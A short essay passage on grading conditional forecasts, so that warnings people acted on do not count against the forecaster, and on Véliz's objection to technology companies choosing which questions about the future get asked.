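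A forecaster who gives a warning should state the conditions, for example "a 30% chance if Congress passes no new law, and 10% if it does". When the date arrives, the grader uses only the probability for the condition that came true, and notes what people did in the meantime. This avoids penalising forecasters for warnings that people acted on, though it doesn't prove that the law changed the outcome.

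Véliz's deeper objection is to letting technology companies decide what everyone else asks about the future. She would rather people asked what kind of future they want, and they can't answer that by recording predictions. But record keepers can take questions from nurses, teachers and parents as well as from AI companies, and publish who proposed each one.
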